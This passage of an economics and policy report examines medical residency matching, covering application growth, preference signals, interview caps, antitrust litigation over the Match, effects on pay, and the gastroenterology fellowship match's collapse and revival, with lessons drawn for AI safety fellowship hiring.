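The 2020 averages were about twice those of a decade earlier. Murphy's *Here's how many residency programs medical students really apply to* gives the 2026 averages separately for graduates of MD-granting and osteopathic (DO) schools. They are the lowest in at least five years, which Murphy attributes mostly to preference signals. Part of the fall since 2020 may come from a change in counting, since some tables now leave out applicants in the follow-up round after the Match, according to AAMC's *ERAS® Statistics*. But AAMC's *Update from Leadership* reported early in the 2026 season that total applications were nearly 7% lower than the year before.

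Applications multiplied even though competition for posts did not get steadily worse. From 1996 to 2020 there were between 0.75 and 0.88 posts per applicant, with no clear trend, and about 93% of final-year US students matched. Carmody and colleagues compare this to a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose 100 people compete for 80 posts and each applies to 20 programs. Anyone who applies to 40 instead will probably get more interviews. If everyone applies to 40, programs have twice as many applications to read and 20 people still go without a post, but anyone who goes back to 20 alone risks getting fewer interviews.

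Reading 1,000 applications at ten minutes each takes 167 hours, or more than four weeks of full-time work. Most programs therefore use exam scores to decide which applications to read. *Perspectives of Stakeholders About an Early Result Acceptance Program* cites a 2020 survey of program directors in which programs rejected 45% of applications on screening metrics alone. Students respond by spending more time on test preparation and applying to even more programs, in case some filters let them through.

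Programs that use similar filters also select the same people to interview. In internal medicine and general surgery, 12% of applicants held half of the interview places, according to research that Carmody and colleagues cite. When everyone applies to many programs, program directors can tell little from an application about whether the applicant would accept a place, and they may pass over the best candidates because they expect them to go elsewhere.

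### Why strong candidates can go without an interview

It can be sensible for an employer to pass over the best candidates. Suppose a second-tier employer has time for one interview. A strong candidate would be worth 10 to it and a safer candidate 6. The strong candidate has a 50% chance of going to a more prestigious employer, while the safer one would certainly accept. Interviewing the strong candidate is worth 5 on average, which is less than 6, so the employer interviews the safer one. Half the time, the more prestigious employer doesn't hire the strong candidate either, so that candidate gets neither job.

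Deferred acceptance cannot fix this, because employers rank only people they have interviewed. The strong candidate and the second-tier employer would both prefer each other to what they got, but the employer didn't rank the candidate, so the outcome counts as stable.

If the second-tier employer could wait for the prestigious one to decide, it would interview the strong candidate whenever they were still free and the safer one otherwise. Its average result would rise from 6 to 8, but the safer candidate would be worse off because they would get the job only half the time.

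*Matching with Costly Interviews* (Vohra and Yoder, 2024) analyzes this problem in a general model. All applicants rank the employers in the same order. Employers can see each applicant's record, but learn what the applicant is worth to them only through a costly interview. They simultaneously choose whom to interview, and then a clearinghouse runs deferred acceptance. The top employer interviews the applicants with the best records. Every other employer risks losing an applicant to a higher-ranked employer, but pays the full cost of the interview either way. These employers therefore skip some strong applicants in favor of people with weaker records.

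One of Vohra and Yoder's examples shows that the top employer can also interview too many people. In a version scaled to 12 applicants, two employers have six posts each, and an interview costs 2.4. Six applicants have strong records, and each is equally likely to be worth 1, 9 or 10 to an employer. Each of the other six is equally likely to be worth 0, 1 or 9.

| | Under the match | If the employers divided the interviews |
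|---|---|---|
| Top employer interviews | All 12 | The 6 with strong records |
| Second employer interviews | Nobody | The other 6 |
| Applicants hired | 6 | 12 |
| Average total value, less interview costs | 27.2 | 31.2 |

The top employer interviews everyone because it gains slightly by picking the best six of 12. That leaves the second employer with an expected value of about 2.2 from any interview, which is less than the cost, so it drops out.

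The problem arises because employers interview at the same time, and it would remain without a clearinghouse. Vohra and Yoder note that the result is the same if employers make private offers that applicants can hold until a common deadline. An agreed offer date would therefore have the same drawback.

In the model, hiring works better when employers interview one after another, starting with the most popular, and applicants can hold every offer until the end. No employer then interviews someone who already has a better offer. But under the same rules, employers could also all wait until the last moment, and nothing would improve, so someone would have to persuade the popular employers to go first.

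Vohra and Yoder also find that employers can expect to do at least as well with exploding offers as with a match. This is a weak argument for exploding offers, because the model assumes that applicants are too afraid of unemployment to refuse a first offer and that employers lose no information by hiring early. The second assumption leaves out the main harm that early hiring did in medicine.

### Preference signals

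Applicants can tell every program that it is their first choice, so some markets limit how many such signals each applicant can send, as *Optimal Signaling Mechanisms for One-round Matching Markets* (2026) explains. In the earlier example, suppose the strong candidate sends one of these limited signals to the second-tier employer, which then puts its chance of losing that candidate at 30% instead of 50%. Interviewing the strong candidate is now worth 7, compared with 6 for the safer candidate.

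Otolaryngology (ear, nose and throat surgery) was the first specialty to try signals, giving each applicant five in the 2021 match. *Impact of Preference Signals on Interview Selection Across Multiple Residency Specialties* reports that applicants got interview offers from 58% of the programs they signaled and 14% of the others. Some of that difference would have existed anyway, because applicants tend to signal programs where they have connections. In *How Changing Signaling Volume Impacts the Importance of Away Rotations*, Hatley, Wang and colleagues (2026) adjusted for geographic ties, exam scores and other factors, and found that a signal multiplied the odds of matching at a program by about 4.3, while having worked there as a visiting student multiplied them by about 12. Only 28% of applicants answered the survey behind these figures, but the results fit with what AI safety employers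 told Teichman, which is that they trust direct experience of a candidate most.

AAMC's *Program Signals* reports that 93% of the specialties that use ERAS participated in signaling in the 2025 season. The designs vary widely. AAMC's *Program Signaling for the 2027 MyERAS® Application Season* lists 30 signals for urology, 10 for psychiatry and 5 for pediatrics. Internal medicine applicants each get three "gold" and 12 "silver" signals. Internal medicine programs invited about 41% of applicants who sent gold to interview, 23% of those who sent silver and 3% of those who sent neither, according to estimates read from graphs in *2026-27 Tiered Program Signals for IM Residency Programs*.

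Whether signals reduce the number of applications seems to depend on how many signals each applicant gets. The otolaryngology figures below come from Hatley and colleagues, and the urology figures come from Nwogu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Society of Academic Urology*. The ophthalmology figures come from the *2025 Ophthalmology Residency Match Summary Report* (2025) and the *2026 Ophthalmology Residency Match Summary Report* (2026), both by the Association of University Professors of Ophthalmology (AUPO).

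| Specialty and match year | Signals per applicant | Average applications per applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Otolaryngology, 2020 | 0 | 70 |
| Otolaryngology, 2023 | 7 | 79 |
| Otolaryngology, 2024 | 25 | 47 |
| Ophthalmology, 2025 | 7 | 82 (matched), 84 (unmatched) |
| Ophthalmology, 2026 | 10 | 82 |
| Urology, 2026 | 30 | 44 |

Urology applicants sent an average of 67.5 applications each in 2024 and about 23 fewer two years later, while interview offers per applicant hardly changed (14.2 to 14.0). None of these comparisons has a control group, and better information about programs may have contributed to the decline in applications.

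The ophthalmology figures help explain why a few signals are not enough to curb applications. In 2026, programs invited 41% of the applicants who signaled them and about 5% of the rest. At the lower rate, someone who sends 72 unsignaled applications can expect about three invitations, so the applications are worth sending. When each applicant has 25 or 30 signals, programs can fill their interviews from the people who signaled them. Other applications become nearly pointless, so the signal limit works as an unofficial cap on applications. But programs can no longer tell an applicant's favorite from their twenty-fifth choice. AUPO is raising its signal limit from 10 to 15 for the coming match.

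Signals can also become a crude filter. In 2025, 81% of the urology program directors surveyed used them for initial screening. *Inaugural year of preference signaling in im subspecialty fellowships* found that directors of advanced training programs valued signals for identifying real interest but did not think they reduced the work of reviewing. It also cites a finding that a quarter of hematology and oncology programs read only applications with a signal.

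*Analyzing Otolaryngology Signaling Match Trends Between 2018‐2024 With Other Surgical Specialties* reports that by 2024, 95.5% of matched otolaryngology applicants had signaled the program they joined, so wasting a signal hurts an applicant's chances. Applicants can safely ignore their chances at each program when they rank programs for the Match, but they need to consider them when choosing which programs to signal. The AAMC lists the perceived likelihood of an interview among the main influences on that choice.

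### Interview caps and an interview match

Ophthalmology also limits interviews directly. Under the rules in AUPO's *2026–27 Ophthalmology Residency Match FAQs*, each applicant can hold at most 15 interviews, and the scheduling software blocks a sixteenth until the applicant gives one up. Programs send invitations on two fixed dates a week apart and may not invite more people than they have interview slots. Applicants have 24 hours to consider their invitations before they can accept any. There is no limit on applications.

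The average ophthalmology applicant had 9.3 interviews over a recent three-year period, so the cap affects only the most sought-after applicants. They can probably spare the extra interviews, since *Effect of Interview Cap on Ophthalmology Residency Match* found that 98.5% of applicants with more than 15 invitations matched. This shows that a cap would do them little harm, but it doesn't show that the interviews they gave up would help anyone else match.

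*Cracking the code on the emergency medicine match* argues that emergency medicine programs had empty posts because of a shortage of applicants, not interview hoarding. In 2023, any two programs had on average only 12% of their interviewees in common. Hoarding seems to be a real problem in some specialties and a minor one in others.

Many interviews appear to be unnecessary. *Over-Application and Interviewing* used a statistical model of primary care in 2021 to identify 31.5% of interviews as unlikely to lead to a match. But dropping them would have changed two names on the median program's final list, which is quite a lot for a program that takes six or seven people.

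The most ambitious proposal is an interview match, a clearinghouse that limits and assigns interviews before the main match assigns posts. *Stable Matching with Interviews* (2025) builds on this idea with mechanisms that eliminate interviews unlikely to produce a match. *From signaling to interviews in random matching markets* (2025) examines when simple signals could achieve the same result without central assignment. Both papers are theoretical.

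Researchers also disagree about which interviews a coordinator should arrange. *Efficient Interview Scheduling for Stable Matching* (2026) describes a result by Lee and Schwarz that employers fill the most posts when they interview overlapping sets of candidates. If two employers interview the same two people and one employer hires the first, the second person is still free for the other employer. Vohra and Yoder reach the opposite conclusion because their model has more applicants than posts, and employers worry about the quality of hires and the cost of interviews, not about empty posts. AI safety fellowships have thousands of applicants, so they look more like Vohra and Yoder's case.

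### The bottleneck in AI safety hiring

A clearinghouse would save AI safety applicants little time, because most of their work goes into forms, work tests and interviews before any offer. Senior researchers, who are in the shortest supply in the field, also lose time when they mark the tests and hold the interviews.

Applying to AI safety organizations takes more work than applying to medical residencies. In 2021 a residency applicant who applied to 70 programs paid about $21 per application, whereas one AI safety application can take a day or more. That effort discourages some people. Carmody and colleagues report that adding a short essay may cut a program's applications by 25%, but warn that if every program adds one, applicants will compete by writing more essays. Some applicants to MATS already do this.

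A shared work test would spare applicants much of the repetition, but on its own it would probably increase the number of applications, as ERAS did. Adding signals should limit that increase. Each applicant would take one test and signal interest to a few employers, who would read those applications first. Employers could keep their own calendars and make their own offers, as they do in the economics job market, where signaling works without a match.

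The number of signals would have to suit a much smaller market. Urology's 30 signals cover about two-thirds of the applications a typical applicant sends. For someone applying to seven fellowships, the same proportion would be about five signals, but one or two would better identify the applicant's favorite.

Vohra and Yoder's result applies less directly, since AI safety applicants probably don't all rank employers in the same order. Some would choose a small interpretability group over a large company, and a signal lets them express that preference credibly. But when a nonprofit and an AI company want the same person, a common match date would force the nonprofit to choose its interviewees before it knew what the company would do. With year-round hiring, the nonprofit can sometimes wait a week and ask what the company decided.

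## The antitrust and pay dispute over the residency match

A match is an agreement among employers who would otherwise compete for the same people. Its ban on outside commitments stops exploding offers, but it also prevents applicants from using competing offers to ask for more money. In 2002 a group of doctors argued in court that this was part of an illegal scheme to hold down residents' pay.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust law on agreements between competitors, covers employers competing for workers as well as companies competing for customers. Courts treat a few kinds of agreement, such as price fixing, as illegal regardless of their effects. They judge most others by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. Nobody knows how the court would have ruled on the residency match, because Congress intervened first.

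### The residents' lawsuit

In Jung v. AAMC, three former residents sued 29 teaching hospitals, NRMP, its sponsors and the body that accredits residency programs. They complained that first-year residents earned about $35,700 in 2000–01, or roughly $10 an hour, and that pay hardly varied with specialty, location or the resident's ability. They alleged a single conspiracy in which the Match removed competing offers, accreditation rules limited the number of posts and made it hard to change hospitals, and pay surveys let hospitals keep their salaries in line with one another.

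In February 2004 the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia allowed most of the case, *Jung v. Association of American Medical Colleges*, to proceed because the complaint adequately described a conspiracy. At that stage a court assumes the allegations are true, so the ruling did not establish that the Match had lowered anyone's pay. The judge dismissed the American Medical Association, whose only specific alleged role was running a database with pay information, but kept the AAMC as a defendant because it surveyed hospitals about pay and circulated the results.

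By one estimate the damages could have reached $9 billion, and the defendants lobbied Congress for protection. Two months after the ruling, Congress added an antitrust exemption for medical matches to an unrelated pension bill. The judge dismissed the case that August, saying that the plaintiffs had won a significant victory and that Congress had "snatched it away." An appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2006, according to the law firm Horty Springer's summary, *Jung v. Ass'n of Am. Med. Colls* (2006). Wayne State University's *Supreme Court issues final ruling to end residents lawsuit* (2007) reported that the Supreme Court then declined to hear the case.

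### What the exemption covers

The U.S. Code's *Confirmation of antitrust status of graduate medical resident matching programs* (2024) makes it lawful to sponsor, run or take part in a matching program for medical residencies and fellowships, or to agree to do so. The program must use an algorithm to match people according to both sides' preferences. The protection also applies under state antitrust laws and covers conduct before 2004. Federal courts may not admit evidence of anyone's involvement in such a match to support an antitrust claim. The exemption does not protect an agreement between two or more residency programs to fix stipends or benefits.

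The ban on evidence ended the residents' case. In its August opinion, *Jung v. Ass'n of Am. Med. Colls*, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia explained that declaring the Match lawful would not have been enough to end it, because the plaintiffs had never claimed that the Match was illegal in itself. They claimed that the defendants had used it, along with the accreditation rules and the surveys, to depress pay, and lawful acts can form part of an unlawful conspiracy. But the Match was so central to the complaint that the judge could not separate the other allegations from it.

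The exception for fixing stipends did not help the plaintiffs either, because the judge read it as covering only agreements among residency programs, and the complaint described an agreement between hospitals and national organizations. Residents who accuse programs of fixing pay among themselves still cannot use the Match as evidence.

According to its title and stated purpose, the 2004 law "confirms" the status of medical matches, which implies that they had always been lawful. The judge rejected that description and held that Congress had created a new exemption. Employers outside medicine therefore can't rely on the law as evidence that an ordinary match is legal.

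### The House investigation

On March 14, 2025, the antitrust subcommittee of the House Judiciary Committee requested documents from the NRMP, the AAMC, three other national medical organizations and four teaching hospitals. It held a hearing on May 14, transcribed in the House Judiciary Committee's *The Match Monopoly* (2025). The Republican chair, Scott Fitzgerald, described a closed market in which applicants must accept whatever terms they are given. Jerrold Nadler, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, answered that the Match was created to repair the damage done by unrestricted competition and still largely worked, though residents' pay and hours deserved attention.

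The House Judiciary Committee's staff published an interim report, *Medical Mis-Match* (2026), on March 27. It draws on 1,580 documents and interviews with two doctors, and urges Congress to consider repealing the antitrust exemption. The NRMP (2025) had already answered many of the same charges in an open letter after the hearing, and Dotson and Curtin defended the exemption in an article the month after the report.

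| Charge in the staff report | Answer from the Match's defenders |
|---|---|
| Applicants can't bargain, because they can't secure an offer before the match and must take the post it assigns | NRMP does not set pay or prevent applicants from negotiating it |
| First-year residents earned an average of $66,712 in 2024, about half the median for nurse practitioners | Government funding and a surplus of applicants keep pay down |
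| Over 95% of hospitals pay all their new residents the same | Research comparing specialties with and without a match has discredited the link to pay |
| The Match worsens the doctor shortage by leaving thousands of applicants without posts | Funding limits the number of posts, and 99.4% of them were filled in 2025 |

The charge about the doctor shortage is weak because when there are more applicants than posts, some applicants will go without under any hiring system. The AAMC took a similar position at the hearing. It asked Congress to pay for more training posts and warned that dismantling the Match without a suitable alternative could disrupt training, Perleoni reports in *House Judiciary Subcommittee Reviews Medical Residency Match Antitrust Exemption*.

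The staff report's argument about bargaining is stronger. An applicant who cannot hold a second offer has little to bargain with, even if NRMP is right that its rules allow applicants to discuss pay. An applicant who backs out of a match can also be barred from future matches for one to three years, or permanently.

The evidence on pay is harder to interpret. Residents are still in training, unlike nurse practitioners, so the pay gap between them doesn't isolate the effect of the Match. Government funding doesn't fully explain residents' pay either. According to the staff report, federal support averaged about $178,000 per resident or fellow in 2023, well over twice a first-year resident's pay.

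One story in the staff report suggests that uniform pay may come from a hospital's own policy rather than from the Match. Stanford's orthopedic surgery department wanted to offer more money to attract an outstanding resident, but the university refused because everyone had to be paid on the same scale. A doctor training there as a fellow asked Stanford to cut his salary because he would be spending part of his time at a drug company, and he got a similar answer. The staff report argues that the Match makes such policies possible, but a hospital might well have them anyway.

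The Restoring Rights of Medical Residents Act, which would repeal the exemption, has been before the House since April 2025 and does not appear to have reached a vote. Repeal would let courts decide whether the Match is legal, but would not itself abolish it. The same subcommittee scheduled another hearing for September 14, 2026, on fraud and competition in health care more broadly (House Judiciary Committee, *Examining Healthcare Markets*, 2026).

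### Lawsuits over application platforms

Two lawsuits filed in 2026 concern the systems doctors use to apply, not the algorithm that places them. In a proposed class action, a physician named Buhrke accuses the AAMC of using a monopoly over residency applications to overcharge doctors. Law360's *AAMC Gouges Med Residency Applicants, Antitrust Suit Says* reports that the case is in federal court in Washington, D.C. According to press accounts quoted by Roth, Buhrke paid $1,691 for 81 applications, and the complaint puts the AAMC's income from application fees at about $120 million a year. Buhrke also alleges that the AAMC bought a stake in Thalamus, a competing software company, to neutralize it.

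In the other case, Thalamus is suing a competitor, Liaison International, and a doctor who helped launch Liaison's residency application service. It accuses both of competing unfairly and the doctor of breaking a confidentiality agreement. Neither court has ruled on these claims.

The 2004 exemption probably doesn't apply to these disputes, because an application platform doesn't match applicants to positions. A common application can also lead to litigation, as these disputes show, but most of the reasons wouldn't apply to a free form that AI safety employers could use or ignore. The risk would grow if one organization owned the form, charged for it and pressed employers not to accept any other application.

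### Does a match lower pay?

The best-known argument that it can is Bulow and Levin's *Matching and Price Competition* (2005). In their model, each hospital must announce one salary before it knows which doctor it will hire. A small version has three hospitals and three doctors, each numbered from 1 (the least productive) to 3. A hospital's output is its number multiplied by its doctor's, so Hospital 3 produces 9 with Doctor 3 and 6 with Doctor 2. Doctors care only about pay.

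Suppose first that hospitals can make personal offers. Hospital 1 would produce 1 more with Doctor 2 than with Doctor 1, so Doctor 2 must earn at least 1 more than Doctor 1. Otherwise, Hospital 1 would outbid Hospital 2 for Doctor 2. Hospital 2 would produce 2 more with Doctor 3 than with Doctor 2, so Doctor 3 must earn at least 2 more than Doctor 2. The lowest salaries that competition allows are therefore 0, 1 and 3.

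Now suppose each hospital announces a single salary and the best doctor goes to the highest payer. Hospital 2 can no longer offer 3 to Doctor 3 and 1 to Doctor 2. If it announces a high salary and still loses Doctor 3, it has to pay that salary to Doctor 2. It therefore bids more cautiously, and Hospital 3 can outbid it with a lower salary. Hospitals also have to vary their bids unpredictably, since a competitor could beat a predictable bid by offering slightly more.

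| | Personal offers (lowest competitive salaries) | One announced salary (average result) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor 1's pay | 0 | 0.02 |
| Doctor 2's pay | 1 | 0.73 |
| Doctor 3's pay | 3 | 1.56 |
| Total pay | 4 | 2.31 |
| Total profit | 10 | 11.33 |

Total pay falls by 42%, and the best doctor loses the most. Output falls by less than 3%, because doctors still mostly go to the right hospitals. In a version with 16 hospitals, total pay falls by 27% to 39%, depending on which competitive salaries are used as the baseline.

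The fall in pay comes from the single announced salary, which an employer can use with or without a match, although the staff report cites this work as confirmation that matches distort pay. Bulow and Levin say they are not arguing against a centralized match, and note that employers in law, investment banking and academic economics may choose to pay all their new recruits the same. They add that medical fellowships seem to pay low salaries whether or not the specialty uses a match, citing a 2003 comparison by Niederle and Roth.

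Niederle (2006), in *Competitive Wages in a Match with Ordered Contracts*, adds that the Match lets a program list a post on one set of terms and switch to another if nobody suitable takes it. In the example, Hospital 2 could offer a salary of 3 to Doctor 3 alone and fall back to 1 if that fails. Hospital 3 then has to pay 3 or lose Doctor 3. If Hospital 1 does the same for Doctor 2, salaries return to 0, 1 and 3.

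Programs rarely seem to use this feature to compete on pay. In the 1990s about 7% had positions that could change in this way, typically so that an unfilled second-year position could become a first-year one. In the model, a hospital gains by using the feature even if no other hospital does, so its rare use suggests that something other than the Match keeps pay uniform. Niederle also points to gastroenterology, which went without a match for nearly a decade. Most of its programs still paid all their fellows the same during that time.

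Comparing fellowships could miss an effect of the Match on pay, a problem that neither side seems to address. Hospitals commonly set pay by year of training, so a fellow's salary may continue the residents' scale. If the Match lowers residents' pay, it could also lower fellows' pay, even in specialties that don't use a match. Nearly all residencies use a match, so residents themselves have no good comparison group.

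*An Empirical Model of the Medical Match* (Agarwal, 2015) used data on family medicine residencies to estimate how much pay residents would give up for a better program. In a simulated market where pay could adjust freely, salaries were still $23,000 to $43,000 below the value of residents' work. The gaps were largest at the most desirable programs, where residents were in effect paying for good training. Agarwal concluded that the likely cause of low pay was the shortage of places at good programs, not the design of the Match. This result comes from a model, but together with the fellowship comparison it suggests that the Match is unlikely to be the main cause of low pay, though it could still have a smaller effect.

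The economist Vincent Crawford has proposed letting the match set salaries too, an idea that Niederle summarizes. An employer would list several possible salaries for the same post, and the algorithm would choose among them. Suppose a laboratory's first choice is Ana at $150,000, its second is Ana at $170,000, and its third is Ben at $150,000. Ana has another offer, which she prefers to the laboratory's post at $150,000, but she would take the post at $170,000. The algorithm would therefore match her with the laboratory at $170,000. Employers would still have to decide before the match how much each candidate was worth to them.

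### What this means for AI employers

The evidence from medicine is of little use for predicting how a match would affect pay in AI. It compares hospitals that use a match with hospitals that don't, but both groups pay everyone on a scale. AI companies negotiate with each candidate, and a match with fixed salaries would eliminate most of that bargaining. Bulow and Levin's model suggests that the best candidates would lose the most and the strongest employers would gain the most. Flexible salaries should reduce this loss but would make the match more complicated.

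AI employers would also have no exemption, and their industry has already had a major antitrust case over hiring. In 2010 the Justice Department accused Adobe, Apple, Google, Intel, Intuit and Pixar of agreeing not to cold-call one another's employees. It argued that this closed off one of the ways employees learn about better-paid jobs, but it did not accuse the companies of fixing salaries. The companies settled and agreed to stop. Employees then brought a class action against the same six companies and Lucasfilm, and the seven paid a total of $435 million to settle it.

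A match would differ from those agreements because it would be public, applicants would choose whether to enter, and its organizers could point to real benefits. But a rule against offers outside the match would also limit competition for workers. The staff report objects in particular to NRMP's "All In" policy, which requires participating programs to try to fill all their posts through a national match. Such rules prevent a hospital from hiring Ana a month early, so the rules that best protect a match from early offers are also the most open to challenge.

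The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission warn in *Antitrust Guidelines for Business Activities Affecting Workers* (2025) that agreements to fix pay or not to recruit one another's workers can lead to criminal charges. Exchanging pay information can also be illegal, even if employers never agree on what to pay and even if they exchange it through an outside company or an algorithm. The guidelines are not law, and they don't settle whether job matches are legal.

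| What employers might agree to do | Likely position under US law | How settled is this? |
|---|---|---|
| Pay the same salary or stipend | Illegal | Settled |
| Stop recruiting one another's staff, with no joint project that requires it | Illegal | Settled |
| Share current or planned pay | Sometimes illegal | Settled in principle, but depends on the details |
| Make no offers outside a match | Uncertain; a court would probably weigh benefits against harms | Inference |
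| Require no answers to offers before a common date | Probably low risk | Inference |
| Accept a common form or work test | Probably very low risk if optional | Inference |

If employers agree not to require an answer before May 1, candidates can collect offers and use them to bargain. An agreement not to make any offers before May 1 gives candidates less time to do this and looks more like a limit on competition. Employers that use a common form should avoid asking about current or expected salary, and should not see one another's decisions about candidates.

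Limiting a match to nonprofit fellowships would probably reduce the risk but not remove it. Nonprofits have no general immunity from antitrust law. NRMP and the AAMC are both nonprofits, and the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia let the residents' claims against them go ahead. The accrediting body argued that its standards were not commercial activity, but the court declined to dismiss the claims against it at that stage. Creating a separate nonprofit to run the match would not necessarily help, because the Supreme Court has held that competitors can still make agreements with one another through a single legal entity they control.

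The antitrust risk of a fellowship match is lower mainly because fellows would have less to lose. Fellowships last for months, and many already offer a fixed, public stipend, so a match would replace little bargaining and any damages would be small. Each program would still have to set its stipend independently. A match within a single program that pays all its fellows raises less concern than one between programs. If Anthropic or another AI company added a fellowship, the match would extend beyond nonprofits and include an employer that hires many of its fellows permanently.

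Organizers could ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department says whether it currently intends to challenge a proposed arrangement. Such a letter would not stop applicants from suing. Employers in Britain would need separate advice on British competition law.

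## The collapse and return of the gastroenterology match

The residency match has run every year since the early 1950s, so nobody has seen how that market would work if it stopped. Economists have been able to study this in gastroenterology, the treatment of digestive diseases, where American fellowship programs used a match, stopped using it, and later brought it back. Doctors enter these fellowships after three years of residency in internal medicine.

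By the early 1980s programs were making offers years before a fellowship began, and guidelines on offer dates had failed to stop them. In 1986 they turned to a clearinghouse run by NRMP, which assigned posts a year before the start date. It worked well for a decade and then fell apart in three years, as the participation figures from Niederle and Roth (2003), in *Unraveling Reduces Mobility in a Labor Market*, show:

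| Year | Posts advertised | Withdrawn before the match | Posts in the match | Applicants | Applicants per post |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 351 | 4% | 337 | 433 | 1.3 |
| 1996 | 313 | 5% | 298 | 277 | 0.9 |
| 1997 | 254 | 16% | 213 | 240 | 1.1 |
| 1998 | 178 | 44% | 99 | 148 | 1.5 |
| 1999 | 35 | 60% | 14 | Not given | Not given |

In 2000 there was no match at all.

### Why the match collapsed

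The trouble began when gastroenterology's leaders, after a study of the specialty's workforce, set a goal of cutting the number of fellows by 25% to 50% over five years. From the summer of 1996 they also required three years of training instead of two. Residents reacted more strongly than anyone had expected: between 1993 and 1996 the number of posts in the match fell by a quarter, but the number of applicants fell by 57%. For the first time, there were more posts than applicants.

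*The Gastroenterology Fellowship Match* (Huang, Triadafilopoulos and Limsui, 2017) attributes the collapse mostly to a perceived oversupply of gastroenterologists and a poor job market. That would explain why residents stayed away, but not why programs stopped using the match to hire the residents who still applied. Some gastroenterologists concluded that a match works only when applicants outnumber posts.

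McKinney, Niederle and Roth (2004), in *The collapse of a medical labor clearinghouse*, propose a narrower explanation. Programs could see the shortage of applicants early because they received fewer applications than usual. Residents knew about the cut in posts but not that fewer residents were applying. Programs therefore had a reason to make early offers, and residents, who thought posts were scarce, had a reason to accept them.

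All of these explanations fit a single collapse, so McKinney and colleagues tested them in the laboratory. They used a version of Kagel and Roth's experiment, in which firms and workers can match early at a cost or wait for a clearinghouse. Each session had 15 markets without a clearinghouse and then 15 with one. Twenty of the sessions began with three highly productive firms and four highly productive workers, plus three less productive firms and three less productive workers. After the 30th market, the experimenters removed two of the highly productive workers and ran 15 more markets. In half of these sessions, everyone knew about the change. In the other half, only the firms were told, and the two removed workers stayed at their computers so that the other workers wouldn't notice.

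| Highly productive participants | Everyone knew | Only firms knew |
|---|---|---|
| Matched early, before there was a clearinghouse | 55% | 52% |
| Matched early, just after the shock | 24% | 47% |
| Workers accepting offers made shortly before the clearinghouse ran, just after the shock | 32% | 55% |

After the shock, firms in both groups made many more early offers. When workers knew they were in short supply, most refused the early offers and waited. When they did not know, early matching returned to nearly the level it had reached without a clearinghouse.

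A lasting shortage did no such damage. In other sessions, where the numbers of workers and firms never changed, the clearinghouse worked about equally well with too few workers, too few firms or equal numbers of both. The infectious disease fellowship match also survived a shortage, with only 0.68 to 0.92 applicants per post between 1994 and 1998. It still runs, although Pfeiffer (2026), in *ID fellowship fill rates rise in 2026 Match*, reports 184 unfilled posts in the adult and pediatric branches of the specialty. The example is imperfect because infectious disease had left the match in 1990 and rejoined in 1994. In cardiology and lung medicine, the ratio of applicants to posts varied in the 1990s, but applicants always outnumbered posts. McKinney and colleagues think that shocks rarely change which side is short, and that this is why matches rarely fail.

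The experiment explains the start of the collapse better than the rest of it. In the last five laboratory markets, about 80% of the best participants were again waiting for the clearinghouse, even where only firms had known about the shock. In gastroenterology, applicants in the match outnumbered posts again by 1997, yet withdrawals kept rising. Program directors lost candidates to early offers one year and made early offers themselves the next, and each post they withdrew from the match gave applicants less reason to wait for it. The laboratory clearinghouse also stayed open whatever happened, and the same people used it repeatedly, whereas most doctors look for a gastroenterology fellowship only once.

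### Hiring without a match

Without a match, interviews moved earlier year by year. The dates below come from Niederle, Proctor and Roth (2008), in *The Gastroenterology Fellowship Match*.

| Fellowships starting in | Match? | Half of programs had begun interviewing by about |
|---|---|---|
| July 2003 | No | December 2001 |
| July 2006 | No | October 2004 |
| July 2008 | Yes | February 2007 |

With and without a match, hiring dates differed more than interview dates did. Without one, programs made offers soon after interviews, whereas in 2007, with the match in place, most fellows got their posts in June, months after the first interviews.

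*The Effects of a Centralized Clearinghouse on Job Placement* (Niederle and Roth, 2007) describes a survey of program directors from January 2005, before the decision to bring back the match. Of the 154 programs, 64 replied, and larger programs were more likely to reply. Sixty percent had made at least one offer that required an answer within a week. At about a fifth of programs, no candidate had taken more than an hour to answer. Nearly half had made offers before they finished interviewing. At 53 of 61 programs, candidates had canceled interviews, which usually meant they had accepted another position.

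Offers were also spread over many months. By mid-November, 11 of the 44 programs that gave dates had finished making offers and 12 had not started. Fewer than 60% of them had an offer open at any one time, so a resident looking for a fellowship could never compare most of the programs at once.

Fellows also moved around less. Niederle and Roth used records of 9,180 gastroenterologists to see how many left the hospital, city or state of their residency for their fellowship:

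| Change in the share who moved to a different | When the match began | After it collapsed |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital | +7.9 points | −9.6 points |
| City | +5.9 points | −5.8 points |
| State | +4.1 points | −2.6 points |

The second column compares fellows who finished before 1989 with those who finished from 1989 to 2000. The third compares the second half of that period with 2001 to 2003. The fall in moves between hospitals is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.02), but the evidence is weaker for cities (p = 0.07), and the change for states could easily be noise.

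One possible explanation is that less mobile people chose gastroenterology after the match ended. Niederle and Roth checked the same doctors' earlier moves from medical school to residency and found no similar decline. But they had only three years of data after the collapse, and the events that ended the match also reduced the number of posts and applicants, which may have affected mobility directly.

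Moving is not a benefit in itself, and a hospital knows more about its own residents than other hospitals do. Niederle and Roth answer that residents and hospitals who preferred to stay together could have done so under the match. If more of them stayed together after it collapsed, some were probably settling for what they could get quickly. The argument is reasonable, but it does not show how much worse the resulting pairings were.

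Without the match, a less prestigious hospital could keep its best residents by making them offers before they had looked elsewhere. Niederle and Roth say that some programs at such hospitals did not want the match back.

### How gastroenterologists restarted the match

Most program directors wanted the match back. In the 2005 survey, 50 of 60 said a match would be better if most programs adhered to it, and many of the others said that "most" would not be enough. Directors worried about whether their particular rivals would take part. Deborah Proctor, the Yale gastroenterologist who led the restart, was answering three or four emails a day on the subject in June 2005, and summed them up as "I want to make sure MY competition is in the match."

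Policing every offer would have been hard, so Niederle, Proctor and Roth proposed giving programs less reason to make early ones. An applicant who had accepted an early offer could still enter the match and rank only the programs they preferred to it. If they matched, they could back out of the early offer, and if not, they would keep it. Graduate schools already had a similar rule for admissions, and a laboratory experiment on offer rules had supported the idea.

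In the earlier example, hospital Z pressed Ana into accepting its post before the match. With a release rule, she can leave Z and enter the match, where she gets Y and Chi gets X. Z then hires Ben, who is still without a post. Everyone ends up where they would have been if Z had waited, so Z has gained nothing. In a larger market, Z could do worse, because Ben might have found another post by then.

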